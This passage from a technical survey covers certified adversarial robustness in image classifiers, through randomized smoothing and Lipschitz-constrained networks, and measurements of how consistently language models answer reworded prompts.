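The proof looks for the worst base classifier that fits what we know. Suppose f gives class A to a share p of the noisy copies of x, and an attacker moves x by δ. Cohen and colleagues show that the fewest copies of x + δ get class A when f has a flat decision boundary at right angles to δ. By the flat-boundary formula, this boundary lies at distance σΦ⁻¹(p) from x. After the move, the share of copies in class A is

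Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ ),

which stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖ is less than σΦ⁻¹(p). For any other base classifier with the same p, class A keeps at least this share.

The certified radius also follows from a limit on slope. If p(x) is class A's share of the votes at x, then Φ⁻¹(p(x)) has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/σ, however steep or discontinuous f is. It is zero when class A has exactly half the votes, so dividing its value at x by 1/σ gives the certified radius, just as dividing a margin by a Lipschitz constant does. In *Lipschitz Thinking*, Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) describe smoothing as a Lipschitz constraint that comes from averaging instead of from the network's design. The slope is limited because the noisy copies of neighbouring images have almost the same distribution. With σ = 0.5, moving an image by 0.1 can change the share of any class by at most eight percentage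 points.

The bound is tight when f has a flat boundary. In that case g agrees with f everywhere, and the certified radius equals the true distance to the boundary, so no formula that uses only p and σ could certify a larger radius. For a curved boundary, the true distance may be larger than the certified radius.

### A guarantee for the vote, not for the base classifier

Smoothing turns the base classifier's average-case consistency, which p measures, into worst-case consistency of the majority vote. It gives no worst-case guarantee for the base classifier.

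For example, suppose f labels a CIFAR-10 image x correctly, and its only errors near x fill a ball of radius 0.01 whose centre is 0.02 from x. Noise with σ = 0.5 has a length of about 28, so it almost never lands in that ball. The vote is therefore nearly unanimous, and g gets a large certified radius even though f has an adversarial example within 0.02 of x. To change g's answer, an attacker must change f's answer on about half of the noisy copies. The networks that Sutton and colleagues trained on heavy noise remained vulnerable to attack because noise rarely lands in such small error regions. A developer who certifies the vote but deploys f alone to save time has no guarantee.

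The certificate applies to the ideal vote over infinitely many noisy copies. In practice, g has to predict from a finite sample, and it abstains when the count is too close. Cohen and colleagues note that an attacker can make the vote nearly tied while staying within the certified radius, which may cause the classifier to abstain but not to give a wrong answer.

### What smoothing costs

Cohen and colleagues took 110 seconds to certify one ImageNet photograph using 100,000 noisy copies, so they certified only 500 test photographs. Prediction without certification took 0.15 seconds with 100 copies, but the classifier abstained on 12% of photographs. With 10,000 copies, it abstained on 1%.

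Smoothing also reduces accuracy, because f has to recognise images under heavy noise. More noise allows larger certified radii but hides more of the image. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues' classifier with σ = 0.25 labelled 67% of photographs correctly. Its certified accuracy, the share of photographs both correctly labelled and certified, was 49% at radius 0.5. Their classifier with σ = 1 labelled 44% correctly and had a certified accuracy of 12% at radius 3.

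The best σ differs from image to image, but choosing it separately for each image can invalidate the proof. The formula assumes the same σ for the original and altered images, and an attacker's change might make the system choose a different one. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) solves this by smoothing the choice of σ as well. One smoothed network chooses σ and certifies a radius within which that choice stays the same. A second smoothed network classifies the image with the chosen σ and certifies its own radius. The smaller radius holds for the whole system, and the chance of a false certificate is at most the sum of the chances for the two networks. The method took about 60% longer than ordinary smoothing.

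The guarantee against attackers with an ℓ∞ limit weakens as the number of pixels grows. A change of ε in each of d values has ℓ2 length ε√d, so an ℓ2 radius R covers ℓ∞ changes only up to R/√d. For a radius of 1.16, this is about 5.3/255 on CIFAR-10 but only 0.8/255 on an ImageNet photograph with 150,528 values, which is less than the smallest change an 8-bit image can store. Covering 8/255 would require an ℓ2 radius of 1.74 on CIFAR-10 and 12.2 on ImageNet. Cohen and colleagues proved that the set of changes certifiable from the class probabilities alone is exactly an ℓ2 ball, so a better calculation from the same votes would not help.

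In principle, larger images can tolerate more noise. Averaging each 4-by-4 block of pixels shrinks an image from 224 to 56 pixels across and divides the standard deviation of the noise, σ, by four. But certifying a radius of 12.2 with 100,000 noisy copies requires a σ of at least 3.2, and the ImageNet classifiers of Cohen and Sun used a σ of 1 or less.

Other methods suit ℓ∞ limits better. Han and Kim (2025), in *Lipschitz-Aware Linearity Grafting for Certified Robustness*, use one that calculates, layer by layer, lower and upper bounds on the value each unit can take anywhere in the ball. It certifies the image if these bounds guarantee that the correct class still has the highest score. The bounds become looser at every ReLU unit whose input could be either positive or negative, so Han and Kim replace some of these units with linear ones, which need no approximation. Their CIFAR-10 tests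 use a radius of 2/255, a quarter of the usual one.

### Networks with a Lipschitz constant of 1

Multiplying the layers' Lipschitz constants usually gives a bound far too high to be useful, but if every layer has a constant of 1, the bound is 1 as well. Many designs achieve this with orthogonal weight matrices, which satisfy WᵀW = I. As Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026) show in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, for any two inputs x and y,

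‖Wx − Wy‖² = (x − y)ᵀ WᵀW (x − y) = ‖x − y‖².

An orthogonal matrix rotates or reflects its inputs without changing the distances between them. Using orthogonal weight matrices also makes the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants a tighter bound on the network's Lipschitz constant, because no layer stretches some directions more than others.

If the full list of scores has a Lipschitz constant of 1, the gap between any two scores changes by at most √2 per unit of distance. An image with margin m therefore has a certified ℓ2 radius of m/√2, which takes a single evaluation of the network to find. For one CIFAR-10 image, Brau and colleagues report that an ordinary ResNet-56 had a margin of 10.2, which fell to zero within a distance of about 0.07. A Lipschitz-constrained network certified a radius of about 0.24 for the same image, which requires a margin of only 0.34.

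After an ordinary training step, the weights would no longer be orthogonal. One solution is to train an unrestricted matrix θ and use the matrix exponential exp(θ − θᵀ) as the layer's weights, since this is always orthogonal. In two dimensions, θ − θᵀ has one free number, which is the angle of the resulting rotation. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) instead update the orthogonal matrix by multiplying it by a small rotation at each step. This takes less computation, and they used it to train networks with up to two billion parameters.

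Image networks also have to combine information from neighbouring pixels. Hu and colleagues proved that a convolution on a single channel preserves all distances only if it shifts the image, with or without a change of sign. (The proof assumes that pixels leaving one edge re-enter at the opposite edge.) Their network therefore shifts some of its features by one position and uses the orthogonal matrices to mix them. Attention, the main operation in transformer networks, is harder to constrain because it multiplies functions of the input together, so its slope has no upper limit. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certified radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

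### Why the limit need not restrict the labels

Limiting a classifier's Lipschitz constant does not rule out even a very complicated decision boundary. Dividing all of a network's scores by its Lipschitz constant gives it a constant of 1 without changing any label. For two classes, a stronger argument uses the distance to the decision boundary as the score, positive on one side and negative on the other. For any boundary, this score has a Lipschitz constant of 1, its sign reproduces every label, and its certificate is the exact distance to the boundary.

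A network with limited layers must still be able to represent such a score. This is difficult with standard ReLU layers, because ReLU maps every negative input to zero. When the layers' norms are limited, they cannot represent even the absolute value function at its full slope. Brau and colleagues describe two solutions. One replaces ReLU with a unit that sorts its inputs, which preserves their overall length, and the other adds each layer's input back to its output. For both designs, researchers have proved that large enough networks can approximate any single-output function with a Lipschitz constant of 1 arbitrarily closely on a bounded set of inputs. The network's labels can then differ from those of the exact score only for inputs closer to the boundary than the approximation error. Brau and colleagues caution that the proof for sorting units, which uses ℓ∞ distance, may not carry over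 to ℓ2, and they know of no approximation proof for networks with several outputs.

### Why training still costs accuracy

A useful certificate requires a large margin as well as a small Lipschitz constant. An ordinary network can increase its margins by scaling up its scores, but a constrained network has to move the decision boundary away from the images. Its training loss therefore typically penalizes margins below √2 × ε, where ε is the desired radius. Hu and colleagues trained the same two-billion-parameter design on ImageNet for two radii. The network trained for a test radius of 0.14 labelled 57.0% of unaltered photographs correctly, compared with 41.0% for the one trained for a radius of 1.

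Requiring margins can also conflict with the labels. A classifier cannot certify two images as different classes at radius ε unless they are at least 2ε apart, and a mislabelled image may lie close to correctly labelled ones. Wu and colleagues, in their work on the law of robustness, cite an estimate that about 3.3% of the data in the most cited datasets is inaccurate or mislabelled.

Some of the lost accuracy comes from limited computing power and data. Orthogonal layers used to take a lot of computation to train, so most constrained networks were small, and they often fitted even their training data poorly. On 400 ImageNet classes, quadrupling the width of Hu and colleagues' network raised its accuracy from 40.5% to 51.7% and its certified accuracy at radius 1 from 22.9% to 30.0%. On CIFAR-10, adding artificially generated images to the training data raised one network's accuracy from 85.0%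 to 88.2% and its certified accuracy at radius 0.42 from 43.3% to 54.9%. Brau and colleagues cite a measurement that each doubling of the CIFAR-10 training set adds about five percentage points of certified accuracy. These gains suggest that the slope limit is not the only obstacle, although they do not show how much accuracy it would still take away with unlimited data.

### Penalties that encourage smoothness

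A penalty on steep slopes is easier to add to ordinary training than a hard limit, but it does not guarantee small slopes. *Parseval Networks*, an early method that Brau and colleagues describe, penalises weight matrices that are not orthogonal. Training balances this penalty against the classification loss, so the matrices end up only approximately orthogonal. A certificate then requires a separate upper bound on the finished network's Lipschitz constant.

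The prototype classifier described earlier comes with a robustness proof, but its training penalty does not ensure that the proof's conditions hold. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* proves that if a network has a local Lipschitz constant of L around an image, and the final layer keeps its answer within distance ε in the network's output space, the whole classifier keeps its answer within ε/L of the image. During training, the method adds Gaussian noise to images and penalises the network when its output moves more than L times as far as the input. This checks only the sampled noise, and random directions rarely reveal the steepest slope, so the paper calls its robustness "empirical rather than certified". With a prototype-based final layer, the penalised network kept about 52.9% accuracy on MNIST under projected gradient descent at radius 0.20, while the networks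 without the penalty almost completely failed. This is evidence that the penalty helps against that attack, but a stronger attack could lower the figure.

### Certified accuracy in 2025 and 2026

The table compares Hu and colleagues' largest constrained networks with smoothed classifiers that Sun and colleagues tested at fixed noise levels. All radii are ℓ2 distances. Hu and colleagues write the smaller radii as 36/255, 72/255 and 108/255, or about 0.14, 0.28 and 0.42.

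| Classifier | Correct when unaltered | Certified accuracy, with radius |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Lipschitz constant 1 | 92.7% | 81.7% (0.14), 68.6% (0.28), 55.8% (0.42) |
| CIFAR-10, smoothed, σ = 0.25 | 86.6% | 57.0% (0.5), 35.3% (0.75) |
| CIFAR-10, smoothed, σ = 0.5 | 73.5% | 49.5% (0.5), 28.6% (1), 11.2% (1.5) |
| ImageNet, Lipschitz constant 1, trained for 0.14 | 57.0% | 41.2% (0.14) |
| ImageNet, Lipschitz constant 1, trained for 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% (1) |
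| ImageNet, smoothed, σ = 0.5 | 74.4% | 64.4% (0.5), 52.4% (1), 34.8% (1.5) |

Hu and colleagues' figures are the highest published for constrained networks. The smoothing figures, which come from existing models without further training, are not the highest published for smoothing. Sun and colleagues say further training would improve them. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) reports that a 2019 method combining smoothing with adversarial training still has the best results on CIFAR-10 at radii below 0.5.

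Even so, smoothing certifies more than twice as many ImageNet photographs at radius 1 as the constrained network does. One reason is that smoothing can use any existing classifier. In these tests, a diffusion model (a network trained to remove noise from images) cleans each noisy copy, and a large pre-trained classifier then labels it. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) reports that this classifier scores 88.6% on ordinary photographs, so smoothing at σ = 0.5 lowers accuracy by about 14 points. On CIFAR-10 the two approaches are closer, and the constrained network is more accurate on unaltered images. Its certificates also take one evaluation and have no sampling error, whereas the smoothing results use 10,000 noisy copies per image and allow a 0.1% chance that a certificate is false.

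Sun and colleagues' method of choosing σ for each image gives one system that works over a wide range of radii, but at most individual radii the best fixed σ does at least as well. On ImageNet, the method certified 60.6% of photographs at radius 0.5 and 48.0% at radius 1, both about four points below the fixed σ in the table, even though its classifier had further training. On CIFAR-10, it certified 8.8% at radius 1.75, compared with 7.3% for the best fixed σ.

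The certified radii are small compared with the changes that attack tests allow. On CIFAR-10, an ℓ2 radius of 0.42 covers ℓ∞ changes only up to about 1.9/255. The leading adversarially trained network keeps 73.71% accuracy under the attacks tried at 8/255, although that accuracy is not certified.

### What certificates leave out

Errors in computing a certificate can make it invalid. The usual method for calculating a layer's spectral norm approaches the true value from below, so stopping early gives a Lipschitz constant that is too small and a radius that is too large. Brau and colleagues describe an analysis that found exploitable errors in the published program for Leino and colleagues' globally robust networks. In one demonstration, the program certified 98.42% of MNIST test images at radius 1.58, but attacks found more adversarial examples within that radius than the certificates allowed.

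A correct certificate gives no information about changes outside its ball, including ones people would hardly notice. The largest radius in the table is 1.5, far too small to cover a one-pixel shift or the imperceptible noise on Tramèr and colleagues' goldfinch photograph. A radius large enough for that noise would also cover an edit that replaces the goldfinch with a pineapple.

A certificate guarantees that the classifier's answer stays the same throughout the ball, even if the meaning of the image changes. The certified MNIST network that Tramèr and colleagues tested failed this way on digits they had altered by hand. Such cases should be rare for photographs at the ℓ2 radii in the table, but a certificate does not rule them out.

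If a classifier certifies its answer for an altered image at radius R, and the alteration was smaller than R, then it would have given the original image the same answer. A user can therefore rule out that the alteration changed the answer, but the classifier may have mislabelled both images. As Brau and colleagues point out, certifying correctness would require access to the true label when the classifier makes its prediction.

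## Consistency when inputs are text

A language model writes a reply to a piece of text, called a prompt. A prompt cannot be changed as imperceptibly as a photograph can, and a single added word can reverse the correct answer. Gu and Chen (2026), in *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*, use a puzzle in which it is raining and rain makes the ground wet. The answer to "Is the ground wet?" is yes, but adding "not" to make the question "Is the ground not wet?" changes the answer to no. For text, similar inputs are therefore prompts with the same meaning, and consistent outputs are answers that agree, even if their wording differs.

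### Building sets of equivalent prompts

Counting changed words is a poor way to measure how similar two texts are, much as pixel norms are for images. The two questions about the ground differ by one word, while prompts with the same meaning can differ in most of their words. In *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models*, Cao, Cai and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 write ten rewordings of each query, which people then checked and corrected. Turning one version into another took about 72 word edits per 100 words on average.

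Other researchers use rules that preserve meaning by design. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) wrote a grammar that changes only a prompt's format, such as its separators, spacing and capital letters. Gu and Chen use logic, for example to turn "if it is raining, the ground is wet" into "if the ground is not wet, it is not raining".

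Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, automated the whole process:

1. GPT-4.1-mini writes several rewordings of a question.
2. A filter discards any that share 80% or more of their words with the original.
3. GPT-4.1-mini checks that both versions ask for the same information.
4. A second model checks that each version implies the other.

People compared about 1,250 pairs and agreed with the result for 92–98% of them, depending on the dataset. The remaining errors matter more for worst-case measures than for averages. If each rewording independently has a 4% chance of changing the meaning, the average hardly changes, but a set of ten has a 34% chance of containing at least one bad rewording. Faghih and colleagues repeated their analysis with stricter checks and reached the same conclusions.

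### Deciding whether answers agree

Many studies have scored replies with fixed rules, such as looking for an option letter in a set place or comparing the model's probabilities for each option. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, showed that this can be very misleading. They gave the model Gemma-2 science questions in 12 prompt templates. Under fixed rules, its accuracy ranged from 25% to 90%, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. When another model judged whether each reply matched the correct answer, the standard deviation was half a percentage point.

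Hua and colleagues conclude that prompt sensitivity is largely an artefact of scoring. Their evidence supports this for average accuracy, but less so for individual questions. People marked the replies to 50 questions from each of six datasets under all 12 templates. The replies were all right or all wrong for only 73% of the questions, and for only 52% on GPQA, a set of hard science questions. Average accuracy can stay the same when individual answers change, because gains and losses cancel. In *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), for example, adding irrelevant information turned 14.8% of GPT-5-mini's answers from right to wrong and 14.6% from wrong to right.

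A model acting as a judge can also be sensitive to wording. In *Global Automation Atlas* (2026), a model labelled work tasks by whether AI could affect them, and 11–16% of its labels changed when the researchers reworded its instructions. *Change the Number, Change the Answer* (2026) found that models grading texts change some verdicts when only the rating scale changes, and that more reasoning barely helps. However, Hua and colleagues' judge agreed closely with their human markers, and a second judge gave nearly the same accuracies.

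Measured consistency also depends on which answers count as the same. Faghih and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 on mathematics problems and measured how often its most common outcome occurred across different wordings of a problem. The average was 91.1% when answers were counted only as right or wrong, but 69.3% when each different number counted separately, because many of the wrong answers to the same problem differed from each other.

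### The first measurements of spread

Sclar and colleagues compared a model's accuracy on a whole task between the best and worst prompt formats. Across 53 tasks, with ten random formats each, the median difference was 7.5 points. The largest was 76 points, for LLaMA-2-13B. They scored answers mainly by comparing the probabilities of the options, one of the methods that Hua and colleagues criticise, so the scoring method may account for part of these differences.

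Cao and colleagues instead took the worst wording of each query separately, which is closer to worst-case consistency. A version of GPT-4 estimated the chance that a model's reply was better than GPT-4's own. For Llama-2-70B-chat, this chance averaged 29.2% over all eleven wordings, 9.4% over the worst wording of each query and 54.9% over the best. Some of the gap between the average and the worst would exist even if wording had no effect, because the lowest of eleven noisy scores is below their average.

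Larger models were not more consistent in this test. The standard deviation across wordings was 13.3 points for the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 and 15.6 for the 70-billion-parameter one. Different models rarely had the same worst wording, so users cannot avoid the problem by learning which wordings are bad. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) likewise found no paraphrase that systematically helped or hurt.

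### Whether newer and larger models are more consistent

Faghih and colleagues tested 13 models with settings that remove random variation between runs. The table gives percentages of questions from TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions.

| Model | Average over wordings | Right on every wording | Right on at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 51.0 | 29.8 | 69.0 |
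| GPT-4o | 55.8 | 40.2 | 72.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 73.7 | 58.5 | 85.7 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 21.3 | 8.5 | 43.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 61.3 | 44.1 | 75.5 |
| Qwen3-32B, with reasoning | 80.3 | 69.8 | 87.6 |

For every model tested, average accuracy across wordings was within four points of accuracy on the original wording, so the average does not show most of the instability. Larger models were more consistent, as were models using reasoning. The share of questions the smallest Qwen3 model answered correctly under every wording was 40% of its average accuracy, compared with 72% for the largest model and 87% for the largest with reasoning. The comparison with reasoning is approximate because those results cover 275 questions and the others cover 388.

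Other studies found less regular progress. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) measured how far accuracy on six multiple-choice tests fell under the most harmful change of each type. Paraphrasing lowered it by 5.7 points for GPT-5, but only 0.4 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 0.5 for the much smaller Qwen3-32B. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, which may have put it at a disadvantage. Typos and other changes to individual words lowered accuracy by 6 to 10 points for all the models. Step-by-step reasoning reduced Claude's average loss from such changes only slightly, from 2.8 to 2.4 points.

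Romanou and colleagues also report that wording accounts for about half of the variance in correctness for most open models and over a quarter for the commercial ones. This share is hard to interpret as a measure of reliability. Suppose a model answers each question correctly in 99 of its 100 wordings. The questions are then equally hard, so wording accounts for all the variance, even though the model fails only 1% of the time.

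*Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable* (2025) tested models on questions about images and found that the effect of model size differed between families. The larger Qwen2.5-VL varied by 2.6 points across prompt formats and the smaller by 7.1, but the larger Gemma-3 varied by 5.9 points and the smaller by 3.9. In *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026) split each model's output score into contributions from combinations of words and measured how much these changed between prompts. Across 50 open models, the changes were smaller in larger models, but many contributions changed even when the answer did not.

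Consistency also depends on what the rewording changes. Gu and Chen wrote 350 yes-or-no questions and four variants of each, and counted a model as consistent on a set only if it answered all five versions correctly. GPT-5.4-mini answered 98.9% of the original questions correctly but was consistent on only 60.3% of the sets. GPT-5.4 was consistent on 86.6%, and o4-mini, a model built for reasoning, on 96.9%. Putting a question into the passive voice did little harm, but when "if A then B" was changed to "if not B then not A", GPT-5.4-mini answered both versions correctly only 72.4% of the time.

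One variant in each set reverses the correct answer, so a model fails the test if it ignores the word "not", which is the textual equivalent of an invariance failure. More reasoning raised GPT-5.4-mini's score to 85.4%, while GPT-5.4 stayed at 86.6%. GPT-5.4 improved from 50% to 94% on nested negations but fell from 92% to 20% on statements about "all" or "some", where it often wrongly replied that the answer could not be determined.

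Results for other tasks are mixed. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) asked four recent models what to deal with first, such as a dog or a watercolour left out in the rain, and found no reliable average shift in their answers after rewording 262 prompts. In *AlienBench* (2026), which scores the novelty of creative writing, GPT-6 Astra's average score ranged from 2.13 to 5.07 across six wordings of one prompt, and Claude Opus 5.5's from 3.80 to 6.57. Each average covers only ten replies, so some of this variation is chance. Creative prompts also have no single right answer, so variation is not clearly a fault.

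Recent models are thus generally steadier than small or older ones on factual questions, but rewording can still change their answers. Random rewordings can miss rare failures, as random noise does for images, and a deliberate search can find many more. Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination-R1*, trained a model to find rewordings that keep a factual question's meaning but lead to a wrong answer. On one dataset, at least one of five such rewordings caused an error for 26.0% of the questions that GPT-5 had answered correctly, compared with 86.7% for the small model used in the training. A model judged whether the meaning had stayed the same, and any changes it missed would inflate these rates.

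### Slopes in the space of word embeddings

A language model turns each token, which is a word or piece of a word, into a list of numbers called an embedding. Its later calculations are continuous functions of these numbers, so they can have Lipschitz constants even though text is discrete.

The main obstacle is attention, the operation transformers use to combine information from different positions in a text. At each position, attention computes a weighted average of vectors from all positions. The standard form computes the weights by taking dot products between vectors, exponentiating them and dividing each result by their sum.

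A small example shows why the slope has no upper limit. Let each embedding be a single number, leave out the learned weights, and take three tokens with values 0, a and −a. At the first position all the dot products are 0, so each token gets a weight of one third and the output is 0. Raising the first value slightly shifts weight from −a towards a, and the output changes at a rate of

(1 + 2a²)/3.

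This is about 67 when a is 10 and about 6,667 when a is 100. The a is squared because a larger a both makes the weights shift faster and puts the averaged values farther apart. In *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*, Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020) proved that standard dot-product attention has no global Lipschitz constant if its inputs are unbounded. They also designed a form of attention based on ℓ2 distances that does have one.

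A vocabulary is finite, so the embeddings of actual tokens are bounded. *How Smooth Is Attention?* (2023) proved that, for bounded inputs, the local Lipschitz constant of attention is at most a constant times √n for a text of n tokens. In BERT and GPT-2, the Lipschitz constant grew more slowly on ordinary text, at about n^(1/4). At that rate, making a text 16 times as long doubles the Lipschitz constant instead of quadrupling it. But the researchers constructed other inputs for which it grew as fast as √n.

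Limiting the slope of a whole language model still lowers its accuracy substantially. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Constants* trained a 145-million-parameter model with a Lipschitz constant below 10, and it reached 21% accuracy on internet text. Matching the 39.4% of an ordinary model required raising the upper bound on the constant to 10^264, which, like the bound for AlexNet, is too large to be useful for a certificate.

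Even a good certificate in embedding space might guarantee little about equivalent prompts. If the nearest other token embedding is at distance 1, a certificate with radius 0.5 for changes to one token covers no replacement for that token. A larger radius may cover words with different meanings, for which the answer should change. Comparing prompts of different lengths also requires a rule for matching their tokens.

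Distances between a trained model's internal vectors are also an unreliable measure of whether two prompts mean the same thing. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (Sadrieh, 2026) cites a finding by Aissi and colleagues that these vectors group prompts by shared words more than by shared meaning. Two prompts with similar wording can therefore be close together even if they require opposite answers, and two equivalent prompts with different wording can be far apart.

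### Training on equivalent prompts

The simplest way to train for consistency is to show a model several wordings of each task. Other methods penalize the model when its output probabilities differ between wordings, much as TRADES does for perturbed images, or when its internal vectors differ. Sadrieh compared these approaches on four models. Training on several wordings raised average accuracy the most, and the benefits of the two penalties did not reliably carry over to new data.

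During training, different wordings of the same example can pull a model's weights in opposite directions. Sadrieh found such conflicts in 57% of the trained weights. Suppose three wordings would change one weight by 3, 2 and −2. Ordinary training averages these changes to 1, while Sadrieh's method keeps only the changes in the majority direction and averages those to 2.5. In models where training adjusted all the weights, the method nearly halved the variation between wordings of the same example, with little loss of accuracy. The remaining variation is substantial, and the method does not guarantee the same answer for every wording.

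*Improving Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Systems with Group Similarity Rewards* (2025) used reinforcement learning to reward models for giving similar answers when a query is reworded. This training made two small models that answer from retrieved documents more consistent without reducing answer quality. Yu and colleagues found that training on the rewordings from their search also improved accuracy on reworded inputs.

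Users can also combine a model's answers to different rewordings of a question, without retraining the model. Cao and colleagues found that most existing methods did little to improve performance on the worst wordings, but that voting made performance more stable. Voting resembles randomized smoothing, but the certificate for smoothing relies on Gaussian noise, so it does not apply to a vote over rewordings. Faghih and colleagues had models reword a question themselves before answering it. Six of seven models then gave more correct answers, but often because they declined fewer questions. GPT-3.5's correct answers rose from 9.2% to 12.3%, while its wrong answers rose from 39.5% to 68.2%.
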